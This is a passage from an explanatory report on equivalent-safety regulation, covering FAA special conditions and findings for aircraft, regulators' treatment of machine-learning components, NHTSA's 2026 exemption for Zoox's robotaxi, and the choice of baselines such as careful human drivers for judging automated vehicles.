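The FAA's *Special Conditions* for a version of the Boeing 737-700 show how the second route works. Another company wanted to add winglets, the upturned tips that reduce drag. Its design kept the loads on the winglets down by relying on an existing system that limits yawing (swinging the nose from side to side) at higher speeds. The FAA found that its rules had no adequate standards for a system used this way. The aircraft hadn't failed any requirement, so there was nothing for a compensating factor to make up for.

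"Novel" here means new to the regulations. The 2014 order tells staff to compare the feature with the technology people foresaw when they wrote the rules, and not to use special conditions to tighten the standards for ordinary designs. A special condition applies to one certification project. Under the order, the FAA publishes the proposed wording in the Federal Register before issuing the condition.

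For gliders, airships and other unconventional aircraft that have no airworthiness standards of their own, the FAA can assemble suitable requirements from the existing rules or adopt other criteria that it finds provide an equivalent level of safety. It must then compare those criteria with whole parts of the rulebook, which is much harder than checking the position of a lever.

### How repeated findings became a rule

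The FAA has repeatedly granted the same equivalent-safety finding for cabin pressure at high airports. Engineers describe cabin pressure by the altitude at which the outside air would have that pressure. Part 25 limited this "cabin pressure altitude" to 8,000 feet in normal operation. On the ground, the pressure inside must match the pressure outside, or the crew may be unable to open the doors in an evacuation. At an airport above 8,000 feet, no aircraft could satisfy both requirements.

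The FAA's *High Elevation Airport Operations* (2023) describes how the agency for years handled this by making ELOS findings on the pressure limit and on the related cockpit warning, which normally sounds at 10,000 feet. The compensating factors included oxygen for the flight crew and designs that limited the time above 8,000 feet. A separate rule required passenger oxygen masks to drop before the cabin reached 15,000 feet. Manufacturers wanted to raise that threshold at airports above 13,000 feet so the masks wouldn't drop unnecessarily, and the FAA required an exemption for this. An aircraft could therefore need both an ELOS finding and an exemption to fly to one airport.

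On average, the FAA issued four findings of equivalent safety and two exemptions a year. Each took FAA engineers between 20 and 100 hours, and the agency assumed that the applicants' engineers spent about as long. It estimated that a general rule would save a total of between $20,126 and $100,632 a year, which is very little for a rulemaking that took more than four years from proposal to final text.

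The new rule took effect in July 2023 and turned the earlier compensating factors into conditions. The cabin pressure altitude may now exceed the airport's elevation by up to 2,000 feet, provided that the system is designed to minimise the time above 8,000 feet. The FAA expects that time to be no more than 15 to 20 minutes in most cases. The warning threshold may also rise during these operations, but the crew must have an indication that it has changed and must reset it before cruising. The aircraft also needs either an alert for when the crew should put on oxygen or a flight manual limit that requires the pilot flying to wear it.

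The earlier findings also shaped the details. The FAA first proposed to allow the higher cabin altitude only while the aircraft was at or below 25,000 feet. Manufacturers and the Canadian regulator objected that a normal descent from there to an airport at 15,000 feet takes about four minutes. In that time, the cabin altitude would have to rise at more than 1,000 feet a minute, about twice the usual rate, which could hurt passengers' ears. The FAA dropped the limit, noting that it had already approved designs in which the crew changed the setting at the start of the descent.

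Rulemaking let the public challenge the judgement behind the findings. Three health sciences students argued that the thinner air could harm passengers, especially infants and elderly people, and that the risk outweighed the economic benefit. The FAA acknowledged that some passengers might face greater risks, but answered that people who fly to high places choose to go and accept the risks of being there, and that those communities need air service. The FAA was arguing that the risk was acceptable, which goes beyond the claim that crew oxygen and a short exposure make the cabin as safe as one held at 8,000 feet.

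A finding can also let a manufacturer use a better rule before the FAA has adopted it. The FAA's *Q3 2025 Transport Airplane Issues List and Release Notes* (2025) includes an entry on flutter, a dangerous vibration of the wings or tail. According to the entry, applicants with designs under older versions of Part 25 may need an equivalent safety finding to use failure criteria proposed by an advisory committee instead of those in the regulations.

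The FAA now wants to do this on a larger scale. In June, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* that the agency had proposed adding frequently used approvals to the Part 25 standards.

### Machine learning in aircraft

A machine-learning component gets its behaviour from training data, not from a design written by an engineer. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, starts from the principle that existing aviation requirements apply to AI unless they prove inadequate. Many of those requirements are broad. For example, the rules for aircraft systems and equipment require any system to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard. Using a neural network doesn't in itself break such a rule, so in many cases there is no unmet requirement for an ELOS finding to address. By contrast, the robotaxi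 without a brake pedal breaks the wording of a rule whose purpose it may well satisfy.

It is difficult to prove that a machine learning system complies with a safety rule. Conventional methods assume that a designer can explain every aspect of a system, but according to the roadmap, such explanations do not readily extend to AI. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that safety assurance for these systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". An applicant can therefore agree with the FAA about which rule applies and still have no accepted way to show compliance.

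For now, US manufacturers develop methods of compliance for their own projects and coordinate them with the FAA. The 2014 order has a category of issue paper that fits this work. It covers new technology that needs no special condition but does need a method of compliance that would set a national precedent. The roadmap acknowledges that uncertainty over acceptable methods is a barrier to getting products to market. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA planned a policy statement, expected towards the end of 2024, telling applicants to disclose any use of AI early. The agency also intended to be directly involved in AI projects because of their "novel or unusual nature". The regulation on special conditions uses almost the same words, so the FAA may also be keeping open the option of imposing them. The methods were still unsettled in 2025. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) describes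 a panel at a US business aviation convention that year on how to clear a path to certification.

The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in operation, and calls for different assurance methods for each. Learned AI fits type certification much better because the FAA approves a defined design. The FDA's distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms raises the same issue. The FAA also wants to start with lower-risk uses and adjust its methods as it gains experience. It already has one example in collision avoidance, where the latest standards replace an older scenario-based design with risk models developed through machine learning.

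The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has used special conditions more openly. Its AI roadmap reported that EASA was already using them to apply its first two concept papers on AI, which cover systems that support people such as pilots and air traffic controllers, to certification projects. One special condition, on the trustworthiness of machine-learning systems, requires applicants to use the agency's guidance for Level 1 applications, the least autonomous kind. EASA has therefore treated machine learning as something the existing rules did not cover, and has supplied the missing standards itself.

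EASA is now turning that guidance into general rules. According to its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, it plans to base them on the second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, and to respond to the requirements of the EU AI Act. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards separate requirements for each domain of aviation.

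## How NHTSA exempts a vehicle that is at least as safe overall

NHTSA can exempt an unconventional vehicle that misses several standards if it finds the vehicle no less safe overall than ordinary ones. This is a broader comparison than the FAA makes when itevaluates an unusual flap lever against the purpose of one rule. Overall safety is one of four grounds for exemption in 49 U.S.C. 30113. In 2026 Zoox used it to become the first company to win an exemption for an automated vehicle that carries passengers.

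### The four grounds and their limits

The regulations that implement the statute are in 49 CFR part 555. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* explains what an applicant must show on each ground for exemption and how long it may build exempted vehicles.

| Ground | What the applicant must show about safety | Must safety be equal? | Limits on production |
|---|---|---|---|
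| Economic hardship | No set level, but the company must have tried in good faith to comply | No | Up to three years; only for manufacturers that built no more than 10,000 vehicles in the previous year |
| New safety feature | The feature is at least as safe as the standard it departs from | Yes, for the feature | Up to two years; at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months |
| Low-emission vehicle | The exemption would not unreasonably lower the vehicle's safety | No | Up to two years; at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months |
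| Overall safety | The vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles without an exemption | Yes, for the whole vehicle | Up to two years; at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months |

Whatever the ground for an exemption, NHTSA must also make a separate finding on the public interest and the aims of the Safety Act, the law that authorises the FMVSS. Under the guidance, arguments about this finding can go well beyond crash protection, to innovation, the environment, accessibility, jobs and transport efficiency. NHTSA could therefore accept that a robotaxi is as safe as an ordinary car and still refuse the exemption, for example because robotaxis would obstruct ambulances.

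The time limit on an exemption restricts when the company may build exempted vehicles, so a car built on the last day can stay in service for its whole life under the terms of the grant. A company that files a complete renewal application at least 60 days before the limit expires keeps its exemption until NHTSA rules on the renewal.

The cap on numbers is firmer. NHTSA counts the vehicles a company operates for fares as well as those it sells, so a robotaxi company cannot avoid the cap by keeping its cars. The overall-safety ground for exemption applies to a manufacturer that the standards prevent from "selling" a vehicle, and NHTSA also treats commercial operation as a form of sale here.

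NHTSA granted the first exemption for an automated vehicle in 2020 to Nuro, a US start-up, for the R2, which Automotive Dive describes as a low-speed electric delivery vehicle not designed to carry passengers. Nuro applied on the low-emission ground, so NHTSA only had to find that the exemption would not unreasonably lower the vehicle's safety. The case is a precedent for allowing an automated vehicle on the road without all the usual equipment, but not for finding one equally safe.

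### From self-certification to an application

Zoox first certified its own vehicle as meeting the standards, as other manufacturers do, instead of asking for an exemption. It wrote in a letter to NHTSA that it had aimed from the beginning to comply with all applicable standards and to exceed them where it could.

NHTSA opened an investigation into that certification. According to the agency's closing summary, its staff inspected two of the vehicles and in December 2024 sent Zoox a report listing several apparent failures to comply. The two sides disagreed about how the standards applied to a car with no human driver. In June 2025 Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith, based on a reasonable reading of the rules. It acknowledged NHTSA's position that even a driverless car needs wipers, mirrors, and certain hand and foot controls.

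Zoox then asked for a demonstration exemption, which NHTSA granted on 4 August 2025. Demonstration exemptions come from a different section of the law, 49 U.S.C. 30114, which lets NHTSA exempt noncompliant vehicles for purposes such as research, training and shows. That section has no equal-safety test. Zoox could carry members of the public but could not charge them, and it had to remove or cover any statement that the vehicles met all the standards.

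On 22 August 2025, 18 days after that grant, Zoox applied for a commercial exemption on the overall-safety ground. NHTSA's *Zoox* (2026), the notice that opened the application to public comment in March, records that the company supplied nine appendices and that the agency then asked for more information about the vehicle, the driving system and its operations. Zoox asked NHTSA to keep parts of this material confidential, so the public docket contains redacted versions.

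NHTSA announced its decision on 30 July 2026, and the exemption took effect the next day, 343 days after the application. That was quick compared with earlier petitions. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the agency had spent years reviewing several of them without acting.

Most automated-vehicle companies avoid the exemption process. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that most robotaxis and automated heavy trucks on US roads meet all of NHTSA's safety standards because they are conventional vehicles with added sensors and software.

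Tesla has started producing the Cybercab, which has no human controls, but Abhirup Roy of Reuters reported at the end of July that the company had not outlined how it would get regulatory approval. If Tesla certifies the car itself before NHTSA rewrites the rules, it will be relying on its own reading of the current ones, as Zoox did, and NHTSA could open a similar investigation.

### The eight standards

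The grant (91 FR 48494) covers parts of eight standards. Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* lists what NHTSA waived.

| Standard | What NHTSA waived | Whom the requirement mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| 103, defrosting and defogging | Windshield defrosters | The driver, who needs a clear view |
| 104, wiping and washing | Windshield wipers | The driver |
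| 108, lamps and reflectors | Some lighting rules | The driver and other road users |
| 111, rear visibility | Mirrors and other aids to seeing behind | The driver, and people behind the car |
| 135, brakes | Manual brake controls | The driver |
| 201, interior impact | Sun visors | People in the front seats, especially the driver |
| 205, glazing | Some limits on abrasion and distortion of the windshield | The driver |
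| 208, crash protection | Rules on where to put airbag warning labels | Passengers |

Most of these requirements give a human driver something to see through or operate. NHTSA used this argument in March 2026, when it proposed to exclude automated vehicles without manual controls from the wiper and defroster standards. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that those systems exist to help a human driver see. The same reasoning applies to the rules on windshield scratches and distortion.

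Some safety requirements still matter when no human is driving. Passengers need to know about the airbags even if there is no visor to carry the label, and Zoox included an airbag label in its filings. Lamps also matter to pedestrians.

Even for the wipers, the argument depends on how broadly one states the purpose of the rule. A car without a driver doesn't need wipers if the purpose is to let a person see through glass. But if the purpose is to make sure that whatever controls the car can see in the rain, then the cameras and other sensors need to be kept clean, and the wiper standard has no test for that. While it lasts, the ban on operating in adverse weather deals with much of this problem.

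NHTSA concluded that the vehicle "would provide an equivalent level of safety". Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, went further, saying in an interview published by Carrier Management that the car's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle".

The vehicle's hardware was fairly easy to assess under a whole-vehicle test. According to Motor1, the waiver under the crash protection standard concerns the position of labels, not the strength of the structure or the performance of the airbags. NHTSA therefore did not have to decide how much extra braking would make up for a weaker door. "Overall safety" would be much harder to judge if a future applicant's vehicle protected its occupants less well but was better at avoiding crashes.

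### Braking, worked through

An applicant on the overall-safety ground must identify each requirement the vehicle doesn't meet, describe how the vehicle differs from a compliant one, and provide the results of any tests that show the shortfall. It must also submit any test results showing that the vehicle's overall safety exceeds what compliance would achieve. Under the guidance, applicants are expected to state the shortfall as a number for most requirements, but a missing brake pedal can't be quantified this way. It is more useful to compare the car's stopping performance without a pedal to the performance the standard requires of a car with one.

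Zoox claimed to NHTSA that its independent braking and active suspension improve tyre grip and weight distribution, giving more control and shorter stopping distances. To support such a claim, the guidance suggests that applicants describe any backup brakes, the hardest braking the driving system can command, and the shortest distance in which it can stop the car from its top operating speed. Those figures suit a car without a brake pedal better than the existing test does, because they describe what the software can make the brakes do.

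Suppose that the figures are good. They still cover only part of what happens when someone steps into the road. The total distance the car travels before it stops is roughly

D = vt + v²/2a,

where v is the speed, t is the time between the hazard becoming visible and the brakes taking hold, and a is the deceleration. The brake standard limits the second term. Its requirement of 70 metres from 100 km/h corresponds to an average deceleration of about 5.5 metres per second squared, and at that rate a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 17.5 metres to stop once it is braking.

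If the new car's brakes are a fifth stronger, its braking distance is about 3 metres shorter. At 50 km/h the car covers 3 metres in about a fifth of a second, so a driving system that takes that much longer than a human driver to recognise a pedestrian cancels the whole advantage. If the system takes a full second longer, the car travels almost 14 metres further before braking. A system that reacts faster than a human shortens the stopping distance at the same rate.

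### Why the comparison stops at the hardware

For this exemption, NHTSA compares the vehicle with one that complies with the FMVSS, none of which yet covers driving performance. NHTSA can hold Zoox to the 70-metre stopping distance, but it has no standard for how soon a car must detect a child.

The words "at least equal" also limit what NHTSA can demand under this ground. An applicant whose vehicle matches the overall safety of a compliant one has met the test, even if the agency would prefer something safer. To require more safety from driverless cars in general, the agency would have to write a new standard through a separate rulemaking, or rely on the public-interest finding and the terms of each grant.

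Those are the main routes by which the driving system enters the decision. The guidance suggests that applicants submit a long list of information about it, including:

- how far it has driven, and any incidents that caused deaths or injuries
- the thresholds the company uses to decide that the system is acceptably safe, and the results of any outside assessments
- how it responds to crashes, construction zones and police officers
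- when it may break traffic law

NHTSA uses this material to judge the public interest and to write the conditions. Applicants may also use it to support their claim of equal safety, so the law allows the comparison to include the driver. But the guidance lists the information as helpful, not required. Morrison also treated the two issues separately. After praising the hardware, he said the agency still wanted to make sure the automated system would "operate appropriately".

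NHTSA looked closely at Zoox's driving system before the company could charge fares because the car has no wipers, mirrors or pedal. But a company that puts a driving system in a car with a steering wheel needs no federal approval first, even if the system is much worse. For those vehicles, the agency relies on what it learns afterwards. A standing order requires companies to report certain crashes, and between June and December 2025 NHTSA received reports of 517 involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance systems that a human must supervise. From June 2025 to July 2026, its contacts with the reporting companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

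### Conditions that NHTSA can change

In the past, NHTSA rarely attached terms to these exemptions, and when it did, it fixed them for the life of the vehicle. The agency found that this did not work for automated driving, because a service may begin at low speed on a few streets and later operate quite differently. Reviewers would have to anticipate every such change before granting an exemption. NHTSA therefore told manufacturers in June 2025 that it would oversee exempted vehicles through letters it could update (NHTSA, 2025).

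These letters have become operational authorizations. The grant permanently requires the vehicles to remain under NHTSA's oversight, and the authorization sets out what they may do for now. The agency issues the first authorization with the grant, and the company can later ask to add places, change terms or use new capabilities.

Baker Donelson and Roy describe the main conditions for Zoox. In addition to the ban on driving in adverse weather and NHTSA's power to halt the whole fleet, they are:

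- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, and all remote operators must be in the United States.
- Children under eight may not ride without an adult or older companion.
- Zoox must publish maps of where the vehicles operate and tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases.
- It must report every month on events such as disengagements of the driving system, lane departures and traffic citations.
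- After an incident, it must supply crash data, video and police reports within set periods.

NHTSA can also modify, suspend or revoke the authorization at its discretion. It can act without waiting for a particular number of crashes, and no number obliges it to act, so the statute sets no threshold for how badly the cars would have to drive to lose their authorization.

Ending the exemption is harder than changing the authorization. NHTSA may end the exemption if it is no longer consistent with the public interest and the Safety Act, or if the applicant obtained it with false or misleading information. Any interested person can petition NHTSA to end it. Equal safety is not part of either reason, so NHTSA would have to treat a poor driving record as a matter of public interest.

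NHTSA decides whether a service can expand, whereas the FDA's change control plans let a manufacturer run agreed tests and decide for itself whether an update has passed. For software, however, the condition that Baker Donelson describes is only a duty to disclose major releases, so a new version could change how every car drives without a new finding of equivalent safety.

The public has less of a role after NHTSA grants an exemption. The agency must invite comment on an application, but for an authorization the guidance provides for consultation with the applicant and publication in the docket. NHTSA could therefore move from a narrow first authorization to a quite broad fifth one without giving anyone outside the agency and the company a chance to object to the steps in between.

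### The objections and the case for the exemption

The Transportation Trades Department of the AFL-CIO, a federation of US transport unions, asked for stricter terms. In its comments, TTD (2026) urged NHTSA to require Zoox to maintain operational control of its vehicles at all times and to report on its safety workforce. It wanted the agency to approve in advance any change in the vehicles' operating conditions, and to collect data on every significant departure from expected performance, including malfunctions and remote human interventions. It also opposed marketing the vehicles to public transport agencies.

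NHTSA met the unions' requests in part. It required remote assistants, who help the driving system when it needs guidance, but they do not necessarily have the control the unions wanted. The authorizations give the agency a say over new places and capabilities. The monthly reports cover disengagements and lane departures, which is closer to what TTD asked for than crash reports alone.

Recent events support the worry about driving. On 8 July 2026, three weeks before the Zoox decision, Morrison wrote to developers about "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders". According to Sidley, the letter called the inability to recognise and respond to such situations a "functional insufficiency". Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* reported that Zoox had also recently issued a software recall over how its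 vehicles handle heavy smoke.

Supporters of the exemption focused on the old rules. The vehicle suppliers' association, MEMA (2026), argued that many standards assume a human driver, fixed seating positions and mechanical controls. It questioned whether those assumptions should keep out vehicles that may be as safe or safer by other means, and supported exemptions as a controlled way to put new technology on the road. The R Street Institute (2026), a think tank, also filed a comment in favour.

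NHTSA argues that a limited fleet under adjustable conditions lets the technology develop while the agency keeps its power to intervene. The fleet also provides data, and Baker Donelson reports that the agency imposed the reporting conditions expressly to collect it for a national standard.

MEMA's argument is convincing for the pedal and the wipers, but it does not address the unions' concern about how the car behaves in traffic. NHTSA addresses that concern through the exemption's conditions, which can limit the damage from a bad driving system and help the agency detect one. Unlike a finding of equivalence, they do not establish beforehand that the system is as good as a particular benchmark.

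### Standards for the driving itself

On 10 March 2026 NHTSA announced that it was beginning a rulemaking on performance requirements for automated driving systems, which it expects to produce one or more new FMVSS. Under the Safety Act, such a standard must be practicable, meet the need for safety and use objective terms, and the test must let a manufacturer make sure that its vehicle passes. A stopping-distance requirement fits these criteria well, but good judgement at a busy junction is much harder to reduce to a repeatable test.

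To help with this, NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium run by an affiliate of SAE International, an engineering standards body. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes the consortium's task as bringing together experts to gather data for the first performance standards. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance for developers for the first time since 2017. Morrison expects the first federal driving standards by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029.

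Other bodies have chosen a different method. On 24 June 2026 the United States joined China, Japan and European countries in voting for a United Nations technical regulation on automated driving. The draft that NHTSA had sought comments on required a manufacturer to submit a safety case (a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use). It also required a safety management system and monitoring after deployment. An assessor has to judge whether a safety case is convincing, which is hard to reconcile with a US system in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles against objective tests.

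A draft bill in the House of Representatives would bring safety cases into US law for automated commercial vehicles such as trucks, using a comparable human-driven vehicle as the baseline. Baker Donelson reports that such efforts in Congress appear to have stalled.

The exemption rules are still changing. An interim final rule of 31 July 2026 lets NHTSA exempt vehicles built before the exemption took effect, so that Zoox can use cars it already had under the demonstration programme. In late August, NHTSA extended the comment period on that rule by 30 days at the request of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group.

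According to Sidley, NHTSA is revising all eight of the standards from which Zoox needed relief. Once those revisions take effect, a new car like Zoox's may comply without an exemption. If it does, NHTSA will have no exemption through which to require remote assistants or monthly reports, or to order a halt. If the driving standards are not ready by then, the agency will lose its means of examining the automated driver in advance.

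## Choosing the baseline for comparison

The choice of baseline largely determines how demanding an equivalence standard is. The Zoox decision might have gone differently if the law had required NHTSA to compare the robotaxi with human drivers instead of a car that meets federal safety standards.

### Six possible baselines

| Baseline | Example | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| One earlier product | The predicate in an FDA clearance | Applicants can often test the two products side by side | The earlier product may be old, or poor by current standards |
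| The purpose of a written rule | The standard in an FAA equivalent-safety finding | It doesn't depend on what is on the market | Somebody has to state the purpose, and the rule must address the hazard |
| The average of what is in use | The crash rate of all drivers in a country | Public statistics often exist | The average includes the worst products and users |
| The best available product | The robotaxi fleet with the fewest injuries per mile | It keeps out products worse than those people can already get | It can also keep out products that would be an improvement for most people |
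| Human performance | A careful driver | It suits a system that takes over a person's job | People vary, and machines make different mistakes |
| The world without the new system | Road injuries in a city if robotaxis had never arrived | It captures the total effect on the public | Nobody can observe it, so someone has to estimate it |

The best available product can be much safer than the average human driver. The UK government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites peer-reviewed research by Waymo, a US robotaxi company. Over 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If that is right, a new robotaxi that only matched human drivers would have more than six times as many of these crashes per mile as Waymo's. A regulator would admit it if the baseline were the average human driver, but not if it were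 the best available product.

The stricter baseline doesn't always lead to less harm. Suppose the new robotaxi has half as many serious crashes as human drivers. Refusing to license it protects people who would have switched to it from Waymo, but it leaves others driving themselves at twice the risk. In a city that Waymo doesn't serve, the refusal protects hardly anyone.

### Which human driver?

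An automated driving system does a job that people do now, so human performance is the obvious baseline. The difficulty is deciding which people.

The average driver is the easiest baseline to measure. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, based on roughly 6.7 million crashes a year over 3.2 trillion miles. That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a sober, attentive driver who switched to a robotaxi only as safe as the average driver would take on more risk. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Nees in which the majority rated their own driving as above average, and argues that this is why "safer than the average human driver" fails to persuade.

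Waymo has built a model of a sober, attentive driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"). *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the company compares its system with this model in scenarios where another road user creates the danger, counting collisions and injury-causing collisions for both. The model driver's response time comes from data on people who had their eyes on the road, and it depends on how quickly the danger builds up. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the model driver can swerve as well as brake. The comparison covers only what a driver does once a conflict has begun, so it leaves out earlier precautions such as slowing down near a school.

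The UK standard is meant to include that kind of foresight. In a 2022 report, the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Great Britain, considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and something safer than the average driver. The people they consulted all wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about which standard to use. Parliament settled the matter in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government published draft principles in June 2026, and both Houses must approve the final version.

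The government treats this as a higher standard than the average driver because the average includes people who have the skills but don't always take care. It defines the standard by behaviour, such as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, dealing safely with other road users and adapting to conditions. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition based on someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

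The government decided against a numerical target, such as requiring a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. It expects early British deployments to be too small to show whether a company has met one. Crash risk also varies by type of road, and data problems at some police forces have made local collision records unreliable.

The comparison with a careful and competent driver rests on the assumption that if each vehicle behaves like one, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. That isn't necessarily true. Software can pass every test of smooth control and hazard response and still fail in a situation that no examiner thought to include because no human would get it wrong. The annual monitoring that the Act requires could reveal such failures, but only after vehicles are on the road.

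The available models of careful drivers are also limited. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that they follow fixed rules and can handle only one to three other road users, far fewer than at a busy junction. The careful and competent driver is the most demanding of the three versions of the human driver and the hardest to measure.

### One crash rate, three verdicts

Suppose a robotaxi has 1.5 police-reported crashes per million miles. The average driver's rate is 2.1, and estimating the rates for the other two drivers requires some invented assumptions.

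If impaired and distracted drivers cover 10 per cent of all miles and have 25 per cent of all crashes, sober, attentive drivers cover 90 per cent of the miles and have 75 per cent of the crashes. Their crash rate is then 2.1 × 0.75 ÷ 0.90 = 1.75. If a careful and competent driver, who keeps to the speed limit and anticipates hazards, has a crash rate a third lower than that of sober, attentive drivers, that driver's rate is about 1.17.

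| Baseline | Crashes per million miles | Robotaxi compared with baseline | Verdict with a margin of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 2.1 | 29 per cent lower | Admit |
| Sober, attentive driver | 1.75 | 14 per cent lower | Admit |
| Careful and competent driver | 1.17 | 29 per cent higher | Refuse |

The result of the comparison with a sober, attentive driver depends heavily on the easily missed assumption that impaired and distracted drivers have 25 per cent of the crashes. If their share were 40 per cent, the attentive driver's rate would be 1.4, and the robotaxi would fail that comparison too.

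The definition of a crash can matter even more. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports an estimate that human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco have one crash every 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million miles, which is 31 times the national police-reported rate. Counting only crashes with a meaningful risk of injury reduces the San Francisco rate to about 12 per million miles. Much of the difference between 65 and the national rate presumably comes from minor bumps that nobody reports to the police, and some from the city's busy streets. A company that compared its police-reported crash rate with the figure of 65 would therefore look much safer than human drivers even if its cars were no safer.

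The draft UK principles address part of this problem. Under these principles, data used for comparison with human drivers should come from similar places and circumstances and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

### Safer per mile, but more crashes

The UK Act's second aim is that road safety in Great Britain should be better with automated vehicles than it would otherwise be, so the baseline is a world without the new system. In debates about AI models, the term "marginal risk" refers to a similar comparison with what people can already do.

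The two aims can conflict because a new service changes how much people travel. Let N be the robotaxi's crash rate and B the rate of the human drivers it replaces, with M the miles the robotaxis drive and D the human-driven miles they replace. Leaving aside other effects on traffic, crashes fall only if

N × M < B × D.

Suppose the robotaxis in the example drive 20 million miles a year. Half of those miles replace average human driving, and the rest are trips that people would otherwise have made by train or not at all. The robotaxis have 30 crashes, while the human drivers they replaced would have had 21. The city therefore has nine more crashes a year, even though robotaxis crash 29 per cent less often per mile than average human drivers. Total crashes would fall only if the robotaxis' rate were below 1.05 per million miles, which is lower than the rate assumed for a careful and competent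 driver.

A fleet that mostly replaced drunk drivers late at night could prevent many crashes without driving as well as a careful person. To compare a fleet with the driving it replaces, a regulator has to predict who will use the service and what they would have done instead, and those predictions may be less reliable than the crash data.

### Human-driven trucks and the BUILD America 250 bill

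BUILD America 250, a House bill, would require safety cases for automated trucks. Under the definition quoted in Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*, a manufacturer would have to show an "equivalent or greater level of safety" compared with a human-driven commercial vehicle. The provisions cover vehicles that are at least 10,001 pounds, carry many passengers, or transport hazardous materials. They would not apply to most robotaxis.

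A lot depends on the word "comparable" in Baker Donelson's description of this baseline. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) points out that truck drivers are trained professionals who do much of their driving on relatively safe freeways, so the crash rate for all drivers is the wrong comparison. The truck's age also matters, because a new truck with automatic emergency braking is harder to match on safety than one built 20 years ago. The definition Sidley quotes also doesn't specify whether the human driver is average or careful.

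The manufacturer would answer these questions first, because it would certify its own compliance. Its safety case would have to describe the conditions the system can handle, the system's testing and cybersecurity, and the company's plans for monitoring vehicles in use. According to a summary by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, manufacturers must also use the safety case to demonstrate specific competencies. Sidley expects questions about how regulators will judge whether a safety case is good enough.

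Under the bill, equivalence alone would not be enough for some vehicles. In *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) note that any automated vehicle that carries hazardous materials or mainly transports children would need a human operator on board. They ask whether this could make those vehicles less safe than they might otherwise be, since the manufacturer would already have shown that its system is at least as safe as a human driver. The requirement makes more sense if legislators doubt that a safety case can rule out a rare disaster.

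The committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026, but the full House had not passed it by mid-November. Congress has extended the existing transport programmes until 11 December (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*). Democrats won the House in the November elections, and Rick Larsen, the committee's likely next chair, has said he will not start from scratch (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). The advocacy group Transportation for America opposes that plan. Its article *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026) suggests that Congress will write the long-term bill next year. The safety case provisions could therefore survive, but the new standard would follow up to two years after the bill became law.

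### What a railway reference system must satisfy

The European Union (2013) places conditions on the baseline itself. Under Regulation 402/2013, a company that proposes a significant change to a railway can show that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, by comparing the new system with a similar existing one, or by estimating the risk explicitly. If it chooses the comparison, the existing system is called the reference system and must meet four conditions:

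- It has proved acceptably safe in use, and would still qualify for approval in the country where the change will take place.
- Its functions and interfaces are similar to those of the new system.
- It operates under similar conditions.
- Its physical environment is similar.

The requirement that the system would still qualify for approval excludes old equipment that remains in service only because earlier rules allowed it. The FDA has no equivalent condition for predicates.

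The railway method works hazard by hazard. If the reference system covers a hazard, the company may treat that risk as acceptable and take its safety requirements from the reference system's safety analysis or record. Where the new system differs, the company must show that the new system is at least as safe, using a second reference system or one of the other two methods. If it can't, it must add safety measures. The company must separately estimate the risk of any hazard that neither a code of practice nor a reference system covers. Companies therefore have less room to offset a weakness in one area with a strength in another than they would under a test of overall safety.

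These conditions were written for trains, but they are also a good test of the human driver as a baseline. People have driven cars for more than a century, so there is ample experience of their use. It is doubtful that the resulting level of safety is acceptable, since the UK government aims to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on British roads by 65 per cent by 2035. The approval condition counts against the average driver, because the average includes drunk drivers, whom no licensing authority would approve, but a careful and competent driver would meet it. The condition on similar functions and interfaces is harder to meet, because a robotaxi relies on sensors and software that can fail in ways human eyes and judgement do not. Under the railway method, its developer would have to assess those hazards separately.

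### Who chooses the baseline

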